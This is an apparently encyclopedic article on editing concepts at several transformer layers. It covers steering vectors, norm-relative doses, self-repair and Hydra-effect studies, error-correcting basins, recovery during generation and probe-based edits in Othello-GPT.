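# Distributing a concept edit across many transformer layers

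## What it means to edit a concept at several layers

A concept edit is a change to the internals of a language model, meant to alter one concept or fact the model uses. The edit can change the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, or the weights that produce those numbers. Researchers use such edits to shift the emotional tone of a model's replies, to make its answers more truthful, to weaken or strengthen its refusals, and to rewrite facts, so that a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". Many edits act at a single layer. A multi-layer edit changes the computed numbers at two or more layers in the same pass through the model, or the weights of two or more layers. Researchers edit several layers in the hope that later processing won't undo the change, but the distortions may add up and make the model's text incoherent.

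### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 24 in the small research model Pythia-410M, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, write this as

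h^l = h^(l-1) + a^l + m^l

where h^l is the vector after layer l, a^l is the attention output and m^l is the MLP output. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: whatever one layer adds stays there for all later layers to use, unless one of them deletes it. They also saw hints of deletion, in the form of neurons whose output weights roughly cancel what their input weights detect.

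*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds a vector to the stream at one layer and subtracts the same vector at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between have computed from it. In all fourteen cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the subtraction removed the effect on behavior unless it came late, around blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. So for most of the depth, the effect still depended on the original vector remaining in the stream.

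### Four kinds of edit

Most edits start from a concept direction, a vector in the space of hidden states along which the concept's value varies. This direction is usually a difference of averages. For the concept "Paris", *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) averages the hidden states of sentences about Paris and subtracts the average for neutral sentences. Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the hidden state, and use the direction it relies on.

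Neither recipe guarantees a direction that captures only the intended concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) drew about 90% of their example sentences from one cluster of topics. A direction built from averages then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction (1 would mean the same direction), and its steering score fell by 46%. In a multi-layer edit, this kind of contamination can enter at every layer.

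Let v be the concept direction scaled to length 1, so that v·h measures how much of the concept a hidden state h contains. The edits in the literature mostly take one of these forms:

- Adding a vector: h' = h + αv. This is steering, and α is the coefficient. The concept's value moves by α, wherever it started.
- Setting a value: h' = h + (c − v·h)v. The concept's value becomes c, wherever it started.
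- Projecting out: h' = h − (v·h)v. This removes the concept's component altogether, and is the same as setting c to zero.
- Changing weights: W' = W + Δ, for some weight matrix W inside a layer.

There are others, such as rotations and learned affine maps, but these four cover most of the ground.

The first three usually use hooks, pieces of code that intercept a layer's output. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, installs hooks at three layers. Each hook adds its own emotion vector at every token position, and again for each new token the model generates.

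A weight edit changes a layer's output without a hook. Adding Δ to an MLP's last matrix W changes its output for an internal vector k from Wk to Wk + Δk, so the edit adds a vector whose size and direction depend on the input. For an edit about Michael Jordan, a good Δ adds a lot when the text is about him and almost nothing when it is about anyone else. MEMIT, the method of Meng and colleagues, spreads such changes over several MLP layers.

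### Why edits at several layers interact

Each layer computes its attention and MLP outputs from the hidden states it receives, so an edit at layer 10 changes the inputs and outputs of every later layer. By layer 20, the hidden states may differ from those of the unedited model in ways that have little to do with v, and a correction worked out for layer 20 on the unedited model may no longer fit. Later layers can also compensate for the edit, an effect researchers call self-repair.

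A toy calculation, not meant to describe a real network, shows how much the placement of an edit matters. If each of ten layers multiplies any incoming change in the concept's value by the same gain g, a change of size d made before layer k passes through 11 − k layers and ends up as d·g^(11−k).

| Edit | Final change, g = 0.8 | Final change, g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit before the first layer | 0.11 | 2.59 |
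| 0.1 before each of the ten layers | 0.36 | 1.75 |
| One unit before the last layer | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| One unit before each of the ten layers | 3.57 | 17.5 |
| Change set to one unit before each layer | 0.8 | 1.1 |

When the layers damp changes (g = 0.8), spreading a one-unit edit across the stack has more than three times the effect of applying it all at the first layer, but less than half the effect of applying it all at the last. When the layers amplify changes (g = 1.1), applying it all at the first layer has the largest effect and applying it all at the last has the smallest. The spread edit always falls in between because its result is the average of the ten possible single-layer results. Spreading therefore never beats the best single layer in this toy model, but it avoids the risk of picking the worst one. If spreading does beat the best single layer in a real model, the reason must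 be something the toy model leaves out.

The fourth row is the main practical risk. If someone finds that a coefficient of 1 works well before the last layer and then uses it before all ten layers, they get more than four times the intended change under damping and sixteen times under amplification.

Setting a value behaves differently because each edit overwrites the current component along v, so changes don't accumulate in that direction. With g = 0.8, a layer shrinks the change from 1 to 0.8 and the next edit restores the missing 0.2. With g = 1.1, the next edit removes the extra 0.1. The final component along v is the same as after a single edit before the last layer, but editing at all ten layers lets each one work with the intended value. Side effects in other directions can still accumulate, since the edits correct only the component along v.

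### How real gains behave

A multiplicative gain describes small changes fairly well. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, nudged the input vectors of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tracked the disturbance through its layers. In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance was almost exactly proportional to the size of the nudge (a fitted exponent of 0.993, where 1 means proportional). But the gain varied by layer. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle, and shrank in the last ones.

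Proportionality has to fail for large changes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final hidden state as the original one, plus the added vector αv, plus the resulting change in what the later layers add. Because those layers normalize their input, that change stays bounded however large α becomes. A large enough addition therefore passes through the residual stream nearly unchanged, with a gain close to 1.

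Gain also depends on direction, so one early edit may mostly vanish while another of the same size in a different direction reaches the end. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change the output, and multiplied the matrices together. In Llama 3.1 8B, a change that enters at the first layer can reach the end along only about seven effective dimensions out of 4,096, compared with about 436 for a change that enters at the last layer. In an OLMo model, the first-layer figure fell from about 326 with random weights to roughly 42 after training, so training produces this narrowing.

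An edit that survives into later layers may point in a different direction by the time it reaches them. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, altered hidden states in OpenAI's GPT-OSS and found that the change kept its size over the following layers but rotated, and its effect on attention weakened sharply. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer and found that the shift from an early vector reaches a later layer nearly at right angles to that layer's own vector. This is evidence against the toy model, in which every contribution lies along one line and ten edits simply add up.

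The evidence is mixed on whether layers damp or amplify a change overall. *SIEVE* (2026), a paper on unlearning in vision-language models, assigns each layer a maximum stretching factor and bounds the spread of an early change by the product of these factors, but the change need not grow. In a 12-layer image model, *Later Is Better* (2026) measured much more amplification for errors that entered early than for those that entered late, which suggests that layers amplify changes on average.

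Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, come closest to the toy's fourth row. They rotated the hidden states of Pythia-410M by a distance of 5 at every layer from 8 to 15. The total displacement was 35.9 at layer 15 and 123.8 at the last layer. It therefore grew about 3.4-fold over the eight layers after the final edit, or by a factor of roughly 1.17 per layer. They report a 24.8-fold amplification because they divide the final displacement by the size of a single edit, although the model had received eight.

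The toy example also makes late edits look more effective than they are, because a model has almost no computation left to use a concept inserted just before the last layer. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered Gemma-2 models toward refusal with directions from sparse autoencoders (networks that break hidden states into many candidate concepts), and looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. In the 9B model, 3% of the directions failed to produce that increase at any coefficient tried at layer 20, compared with 46% at layer 36. But the coefficients were the same raw numbers at both layers, so part of this gap may come from a difference in the edits' effective strength.

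Editing at every layer does not reliably work better than editing at one. *First-Order Steering* (2026) computed steering vectors for all layers at once and found that the benefit over a single layer depended on the model.

### The same coefficient is a different dose at each layer

The length, or norm, of the hidden state changes with depth. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), Heimersheim and Turner found that it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, or nearly fivefold in total. The pattern varies by model. Over the layers it analyzed, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Heimersheim and Turner also found that the norm falls across some layers in some EleutherAI models.

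This matters because most transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each attention or MLP computation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) spells out the consequence: what a layer computes depends far more on the direction of the hidden state than on its length. An added vector αv turns that direction by an amount that depends on the ratio of α to the norm of h. With α = 10, the addition is 20% of a hidden state of norm 50 and 4% of one of norm 250. Xenos and colleagues make the same point about using one fixed coefficient everywhere, which could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Their remedy is to set the dose as a fraction of the norm:

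h' = h + α‖h‖v

With a relative coefficient, α = 0.1 means a tenth of the hidden state's norm at any depth and in any model. Meng and colleagues set a similar limit when they rewrite facts, capping the target change at three quarters of the hidden state's norm in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and at three tenths in the larger GPT-NeoX. The relative size of the edit can still vary between layers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which steers emotion in a speech model, scales each layer's vector by that layer's median norm, and its code then multiplies the result by a factor that falls steadily to zero at layer 31.

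The gain also depends on whether norm growth is taken into account. If a vector added at layer 5 of GPT2-XL passed through the later layers unchanged, its raw gain would be 1 at every layer, but its share of the hidden state would fall to about a fifth of its initial value by layer 41. Measured by share, the gain is about 0.96 per layer. Norm growth can also inflate raw readings of a concept's value. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the component of the hidden state along a trait direction rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, but as a fraction of the norm it was 0.19 at layer 8 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24.

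The length of a hidden state also matters. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes on hidden states with and without their length and concluded that concepts sit mainly in the direction. Vardhan and Teja found that rotating hidden states by a distance of 1 raised the model's prediction error about 43 times as much as stretching or shrinking them by the same distance. But changing the length did more damage to subject–verb agreement. At a distance of 5, it reduced accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, while rotation reduced it by only 1.6. An edit that increases the length at layer after layer could therefore do harm that a check on direction would miss.

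### Measuring whether an edit worked

Fluency is how natural the output text is. The commonest measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

Pythia-410M had an average loss of 4.107 on Vardhan and Teja's test sentences. This is a perplexity of 60.7, the same uncertainty as an even choice among about 61 tokens. Rotations of size 5 added 3.757 to the loss, which raised the perplexity to about 2,600.

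This use of perplexity tests an edited model on ordinary text. Others take the text that the edited model writes and score it with the unedited model. There is a catch, since a text that repeats one word forever is easy to predict and can get an excellent perplexity. N-gram entropy covers that gap by measuring the variety of short word sequences. Meng and colleagues compute it as

−(2/3 Σ f₂ log₂ f₂ + 4/3 Σ f₃ log₂ f₃)

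where f₂ and f₃ are the relative frequencies of each two-word and three-word sequence in the text. "Baseball baseball baseball baseball" scores zero. A random jumble of words scores high, so entropy has a blind spot of its own and the two kinds of check work best together. Khan and colleagues threw out any output that repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, and also any whose perplexity under the unsteered model exceeded about 148. Together with a minimum length, these rules removed roughly 24% of their outputs at layer 20.

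Edits to facts have three more measures. Efficacy measures whether the model now gives "baseball" a higher probability than "basketball" on the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is the same test on rephrasings, such as "What sport does he play professionally?" Specificity measures whether other facts are unchanged, such as Kobe Bryant playing basketball. Some benchmarks are stricter and count a success only when the right answer is the model's top prediction. Meng and colleagues combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

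The fine-tuning baseline shows why efficacy alone is a poor measure of an edit. After ordinary further training on 10,000 false facts, GPT-J reached 99.4% efficacy and 77.0% generalization, but its specificity fell from 83.5% to 46.9%. Its n-gram entropy also fell, from 622.4 to 293.9 on the paper's scale, because the model could no longer write normal text about the facts it had learned.

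## How later layers weaken or undo an edit

The usual argument for editing several layers is that later layers counteract an edit made at only one. The evidence comes from three situations that are easy to confuse. When researchers delete part of a model, other parts compensate for some of the loss. When they add a vector to the residual stream, later layers may shrink it. When they steer a model as it generates text, the model sometimes goes off topic and then returns to the question while the steering is still on. Most concept edits add something, but the best-known experiments are about deletion.

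### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model completes factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's contribution to the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation) and let every later layer respond. They averaged over 15 such replacements.

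McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, deleting a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though a deletion can also break later layers that depend on it. They then recomputed every layer's direct effect after a deletion. When they deleted attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLP layers, which push the top answer's logit down in the intact model, pushed it down less after the deletion.

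Across all 1,209 prompts, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. Past layer 13, the compensation always fell short of the loss. The pattern was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit of compensation to direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs suppressing the logit less, and very little came from attention layers taking over.

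This model learned to compensate even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the explanation here, although earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of it.

### Single attention heads

Deleting a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore deleted one attention head at a time (an attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel) and used ordinary text from the models' training data, a million tokens of it for Pythia-1B. They define

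self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, where deleting the head improved the prediction. A single figure such as 70% therefore can't describe how much of a head's effect later layers restore on each token.

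Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms. One is the rescaling of the hidden state, a step called LayerNorm. Deleting a head usually shortens the final hidden state, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets bigger. With S and S′ as the scaling factors before and after the deletion,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the deletion shrinks the scaling factor by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling has offset more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though no later head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100% to get a usable number, and they treat the result as a rough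 indication. How often the hidden state shrinks also depends on how the head is deleted. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, resample ablation shortened the hidden state 91% of the time, and replacing the output with zeros did so every time.

An added vector usually has the opposite effect. It lengthens the hidden state, and the normalization then shrinks everything else.

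The other mechanism is anti-erasure, the single-neuron version of the MLP brake. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, reacting to it, subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Deleting the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the measured self-repair is 0.7x. A few neurons often produce much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

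Rushing and Nanda initially thought that models had a dedicated self-repair mechanism, but the LayerNorm result made them doubt it. Deletion can produce internal states that no text would produce, and some of the apparent repair may be a side effect of this.

### Deletion as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take this doubt much further. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed attribute. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting such a neuron, they moved its activation v along a scale,

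λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. The normal value is λ = 1, the midpoint is 0, and the value for the opposite statement is −1.

Suppose the neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so m = 4 and, for the true statement, Δ = −2. Removing the signal that separates true from false means setting the neuron to 4. A standard deletion sets it to zero instead. For the true statement this gives λ = −4, which is four times as far from the midpoint as the value for the false statement. For the false statement it gives λ = +4, which makes the original signal four times as strong. The deletion therefore pushes the neuron far outside its normal range, in a direction that depends on the prompt.

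Other ways of deleting have related problems. Replacing a neuron's value with its average gives a dose near zero across many statements, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction on single pairs. In resample ablation, almost nothing changes if the prompt that supplies the replacement has the same answer, but the signal flips if it has the opposite answer. This could explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

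The main claim, though, is about what later parts do when the dose stays within the normal range. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict and fitted

E(λ) = own + γλ

with a fixed slope γ for each unit. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight: it opposes the signal all the time, and opposes it less when the signal weakens. Suppose own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5. In the intact model the unit contributes −0.3, so it works against the correct answer. At λ = 0 it contributes +0.2. Someone who only compares the model before and after a deletion sees a unit that has come to the rescue. At λ = −4 the formula gives +2.2, which would look like a spectacular rescue, although the real responses level off outside the normal range.

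Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at held-out doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The researchers had picked units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the high share of counterweights may not hold for models in general. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This is consistent with the earlier 30% because swapping a value, unlike deletion, doesn't necessarily shorten the hidden state.

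It is unclear how much of the older evidence this overturns, because Ahmad and colleagues retested only one earlier case, a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights. They did not rerun the experiments on factual prompts or general text, but they conjecture that the result extends to them. The conjecture is plausible for the late MLP layers and the anti-erasure neurons, which already look like counterweights in the original studies. The attention layer that contributed more after a deletion is harder to judge, since nobody has measured its response at intermediate doses.

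*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes dormant backups in the same GPT-2 circuit. When Gong and colleagues deleted the three main heads that copy the name, the margin between the right and the wrong name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Deleting those heads together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate deletions. The backups responded to the loss of these three heads in particular, not to damage in general. When Gong and colleagues instead deleted 16 other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, their method did worse than chance at picking out the backups.

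But this doesn't show that the backups switch on. A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and would look dormant, even though it responds linearly to the main heads. Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out that some units really stay inactive until a deletion.

If later layers offset the same fraction of any change within the normal range, a stronger concept edit has a larger net effect. If they compensate only when a signal disappears, they would not affect mild steering but would counteract complete erasure.

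### Damping of an added vector

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a general damping mechanism. In five of seven model families, what one layer adds to the residual stream points partly against what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this opposition, and neither do layers further apart. The pattern is absent early in pretraining and appears later, mostly in the first two thirds of the layers.

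Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the previous one by rescaling the previous layer's contribution before the next layer received it. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer's opposition to it grew roughly in proportion. When they removed it, the next layer often pushed in the same direction as the missing contribution. The correction began to weaken beyond double strength, which they suggest may be one reason steering often needs very large coefficients.

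How the next layer responds to a change depends on the change's direction. Using the layer's Jacobian, Patrawala and colleagues found some directions in which it cancels a change almost completely (an eigenvalue near −1) and others in which it reinforces the change by about half (an eigenvalue near 0.5). In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 directions had negative eigenvalues, meaning the layer opposes changes along them. Whether an edit survives may therefore depend more on its direction than on how many layers it covers. Patrawala and colleagues propose steering along directions that the next layer leaves alone, but they haven't tested this. They also scaled the layers' own outputs, and a steering vector added from outside might meet more or less opposition.

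Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured damping over almost the whole depth of six models. They rotated the hidden state at layer 2 by different angles and looked at the resulting difference near the end of the model. Rotations had little effect up to a certain angle and much more beyond it. Researchers call the range with little effect an activation plateau.

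A smaller edit is enough to leave the plateau along a concept direction than along a mixture of two such directions. The fitted exponent is about 2.3, where 2 would mean no preference for concept directions. The difference is small. If the model is equally sensitive to two concepts, an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than either one alone to leave the plateau. A clean concept direction is therefore slightly less prone to damping than a contaminated one, but far from immune to it.

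*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) tracked an edit through the layers of diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole draft in repeated steps. The edit changed the model's internal estimate of how far this process had got. After an edit at layer 6, probe readings at later layers drifted back towards their normal values and nearly matched them by the last blocks, though edits towards extreme values left a lasting difference. This fits a plateau, but the result comes from a different kind of model, which can probably recompute the edited variable from the draft itself.

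### Error-correcting basins

A study from the interpretability company Goodfire offers a geometric picture of the same behavior. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, start with a hidden state x, choose a direction u at right angles to it, and walk around the circle

γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. Every point on the circle has the same length, so only direction changes. They run each point through one or more layers and record how long the result is and how fast it moves as θ changes. Where it moves slowly, the layers squeeze neighboring states together, and the slow region is a basin. Where it moves quickly, they pull neighboring states apart.

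Hidden states from real text sit in such basins. When a circle passes through two real states, there is usually a fast region between them, which Finlayson and colleagues call a barrier. They also built synthetic states with the same average and covariances as real ones, and pairs of these generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996 across the models (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

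Real states also grow moderately in length from layer to layer, while synthetic ones often shrink at first. As synthetic states pass through more layers, their growth approaches that of real states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving them into more natural regions. That is reasonable, but a more natural growth rate doesn't show that an edited state returns to where it was before the edit, because the model could make the state more natural and still keep the new concept.

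Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for complying and one for refusing. They asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the later tokens tended to fall into that basin without further steering. If steering moves a state across a barrier between basins, the same error correction that removes a small edit might help a larger one persist.

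They tested the idea by steering a Llama model from English to Chinese at one layer. Instead of using a fixed strength, they chose a strength for each token that put the state at the slowest point of the neighboring basin. On text outside the tuning data, the share of non-Chinese tokens fell from 8.2% with the best fixed strength to 6.6%, and the share of Chinese tokens rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. The gains were smaller on Wikipedia text, which they had used for tuning. The basins are therefore useful for setting the strength, but a well-tuned fixed strength already gets most of the benefit. It is still unknown whether concepts subtler than refusal or a change of language have such clear barriers.

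### Recovery while the model writes

The effects described so far occur within one pass through the layers. But a model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass takes the text so far as input. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found a kind of recovery that uses this earlier text. They asked models 38 "explain how" questions while steering every generated token towards an unrelated concept from a sparse autoencoder. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

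Another language model split the answers into attempts and scored each one. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength for each concept so that first attempts were poor but still readable. In a separate test, recoveries became rare when the steering was much weaker or stronger. The 3.8% rate was therefore measured under conditions that favor recovery, but it counts only explicit restarts and misses answers that gradually recover without one.

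McKenzie and colleagues then searched for features that differ between on-topic and off-topic answers, found 26, and set them to zero during steering. The share of answers with repeated attempts fell by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful recovery fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features of similar activity to zero didn't lower the share of answers with repeated attempts. The 26 features therefore contribute to repeated attempts, but most repeated attempts happen without them.

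Much of the effect comes from the off-topic text itself, which can trigger a restart without steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. Active steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. In the matching steered runs, the model restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts succeeded.

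The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance with no help, 30.4 when the model continued from a relevant passage the researchers had supplied, and 54.5 after the model corrected itself. Having relevant text to continue from accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from something specific to the model's own correction or from internal features that stay active afterwards.

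Restarts are a different problem from damping across layers. The model can restart its answer even when the steering vector reaches the last layer at full strength on every token, because the text gives it another source of information. McKenzie and colleagues edited only one layer, so nobody knows whether a multi-layer edit would reduce the restarts or just make the first attempt worse.

### Does repair justify editing many layers?

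Later layers often weaken a single edit, and the argument for multi-layer editing starts from this premise. But the strongest evidence for it comes from deleting heads and layers, and many single-layer steering edits work. When *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* subtracted a steering vector back out at a later layer, the effect on behavior disappeared, which would be odd if the layers in between had already cancelled the vector.

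A fading probe reading is also weak evidence that later layers have weakened an edit, because the edit can change direction without losing its effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, early shifts turned away from the later layers' own vectors, but the shifts from different starting layers still ended up in about three groups of similar directions. A probe for the original direction would have missed most of this.

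The next premise, that damping calls for editing more layers, doesn't hold if damping is proportional, as counterweights suggest. In that case, a single edit with a larger coefficient or at a later layer works just as well, as in the earlier toy calculation. Plateaus may count against spreading the edit, since a model could absorb several small pushes but not one large one. The small pushes can still get past the plateau together if they build up faster than the layers absorb them.

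A better reason to repeat an edit is that intermediate layers may use the edited value, or that the model may rebuild the old value from other tokens at several depths. Whether either reason applies depends on the concept and the model, and a researcher can check by tracking the concept's value from layer to layer.

The last premise is that multi-layer edits survive later layers better than single-layer edits do. Only one published experiment seems to have compared the two directly. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how models judge the mood and genre of a story, steered happiness with probe directions and measured the concept at layers throughout the model. The effect of an edit at layer 8 alone vanished within a few layers, while the effect of edits at layers 7 to 14 lasted to the output.

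The argument predicts this result, but the experiment appears in a short appendix, with results shown as plots and no mention of matching the total strength of the edits. Eight edits may have added more in total than one. The last edit was also six layers closer to the output, so it had fewer layers in which to fade. A fair test would include a single edit at layer 8 with the combined strength of all eight, and another single edit at layer 14. No published study seems to measure repair with these controls.

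Comparisons of behavior are more common. *PIVOT* (2026), which steers a model towards particular tutoring moves, compared edits of equal total strength and found that editing every other layer from 6 to 28 beat editing layer 20 alone for every move. This is good evidence that spreading can help, though repair may not be the reason. The early layers contributed most, and the single-layer edit was fairly late. Putting the combined strength of twelve edits into one layer can also push the hidden state well outside its normal range, so damage at layer 20 may explain part of the gap.

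Other results are mixed. *Where to Steer* (2026) compared edits at one, two and three layers and found that open-ended answers generally improved with more than one. On multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best with one method of making the vectors, and a single layer worked best with another. In *First-Order Steering*, editing all layers raised the average score for following the target behaviors from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% on Gemma, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on Mistral. The Mistral result would be hard to explain if single-layer edits failed mainly because later layers undo them, and repeating the edit solved that problem.

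Repeating an edit across layers can also make the text less fluent. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), simple multi-layer steering consistently caused oversteering and a collapse in fluency. The paper attributes this to disturbances that compound when each edit is made without accounting for the earlier ones. Its own method also edits several layers, but it uses only features whose directions are consistent from layer to layer, and the text stayed fluent in every model and dataset tested.

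## Rewriting or erasing a probed concept at every layer

The board game Othello is one of the few settings where researchers can say exactly what a model should output after a concept edit, because the rules determine which moves become legal when a square changes. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only the sequence of squares played, not the board or the rules. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

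### Changing one square

Li and colleagues tested whether the model keeps track of the board by training probes to predict from the hidden state whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong after layer 7. On an untrained network, the error for the same kind of probe stayed at around 26%.

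The edit runs this probe in reverse. Training adjusts the probe's weights until its output matches the board. The edit keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the hidden state x until the output matches B′, a board with one square changed:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L is the cross-entropy loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) and α is the step size. Li and colleagues take several such steps at a starting layer, only at the last token position. They then run the model for one more layer, edit its output in the same way, and repeat this until the last layer.

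They edited the later layers too because the hidden states at earlier positions still described the old board, and attention brought that information back. In one example, they changed the square C4 at layer 5, and the next layer changed it back. They edited it again, and after a few more layers the model stopped reversing the change.

As with setting a value, repeated edits shouldn't add up much, because the gradient is close to zero once the probe assigns the new color a high probability.

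Li and colleagues scored each edit by comparing the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most probable moves. They counted both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, so one wrong move counts as two errors. They tested 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that can't. Before the edit, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors, respectively, against the altered boards. Editing layers 4 to 8 reduced the averages to 0.12 and 0.06, or about one wrong move per 17 and 33 positions. The result on impossible positions is especially convincing because the model can't have memorized moves for boards that never occur.

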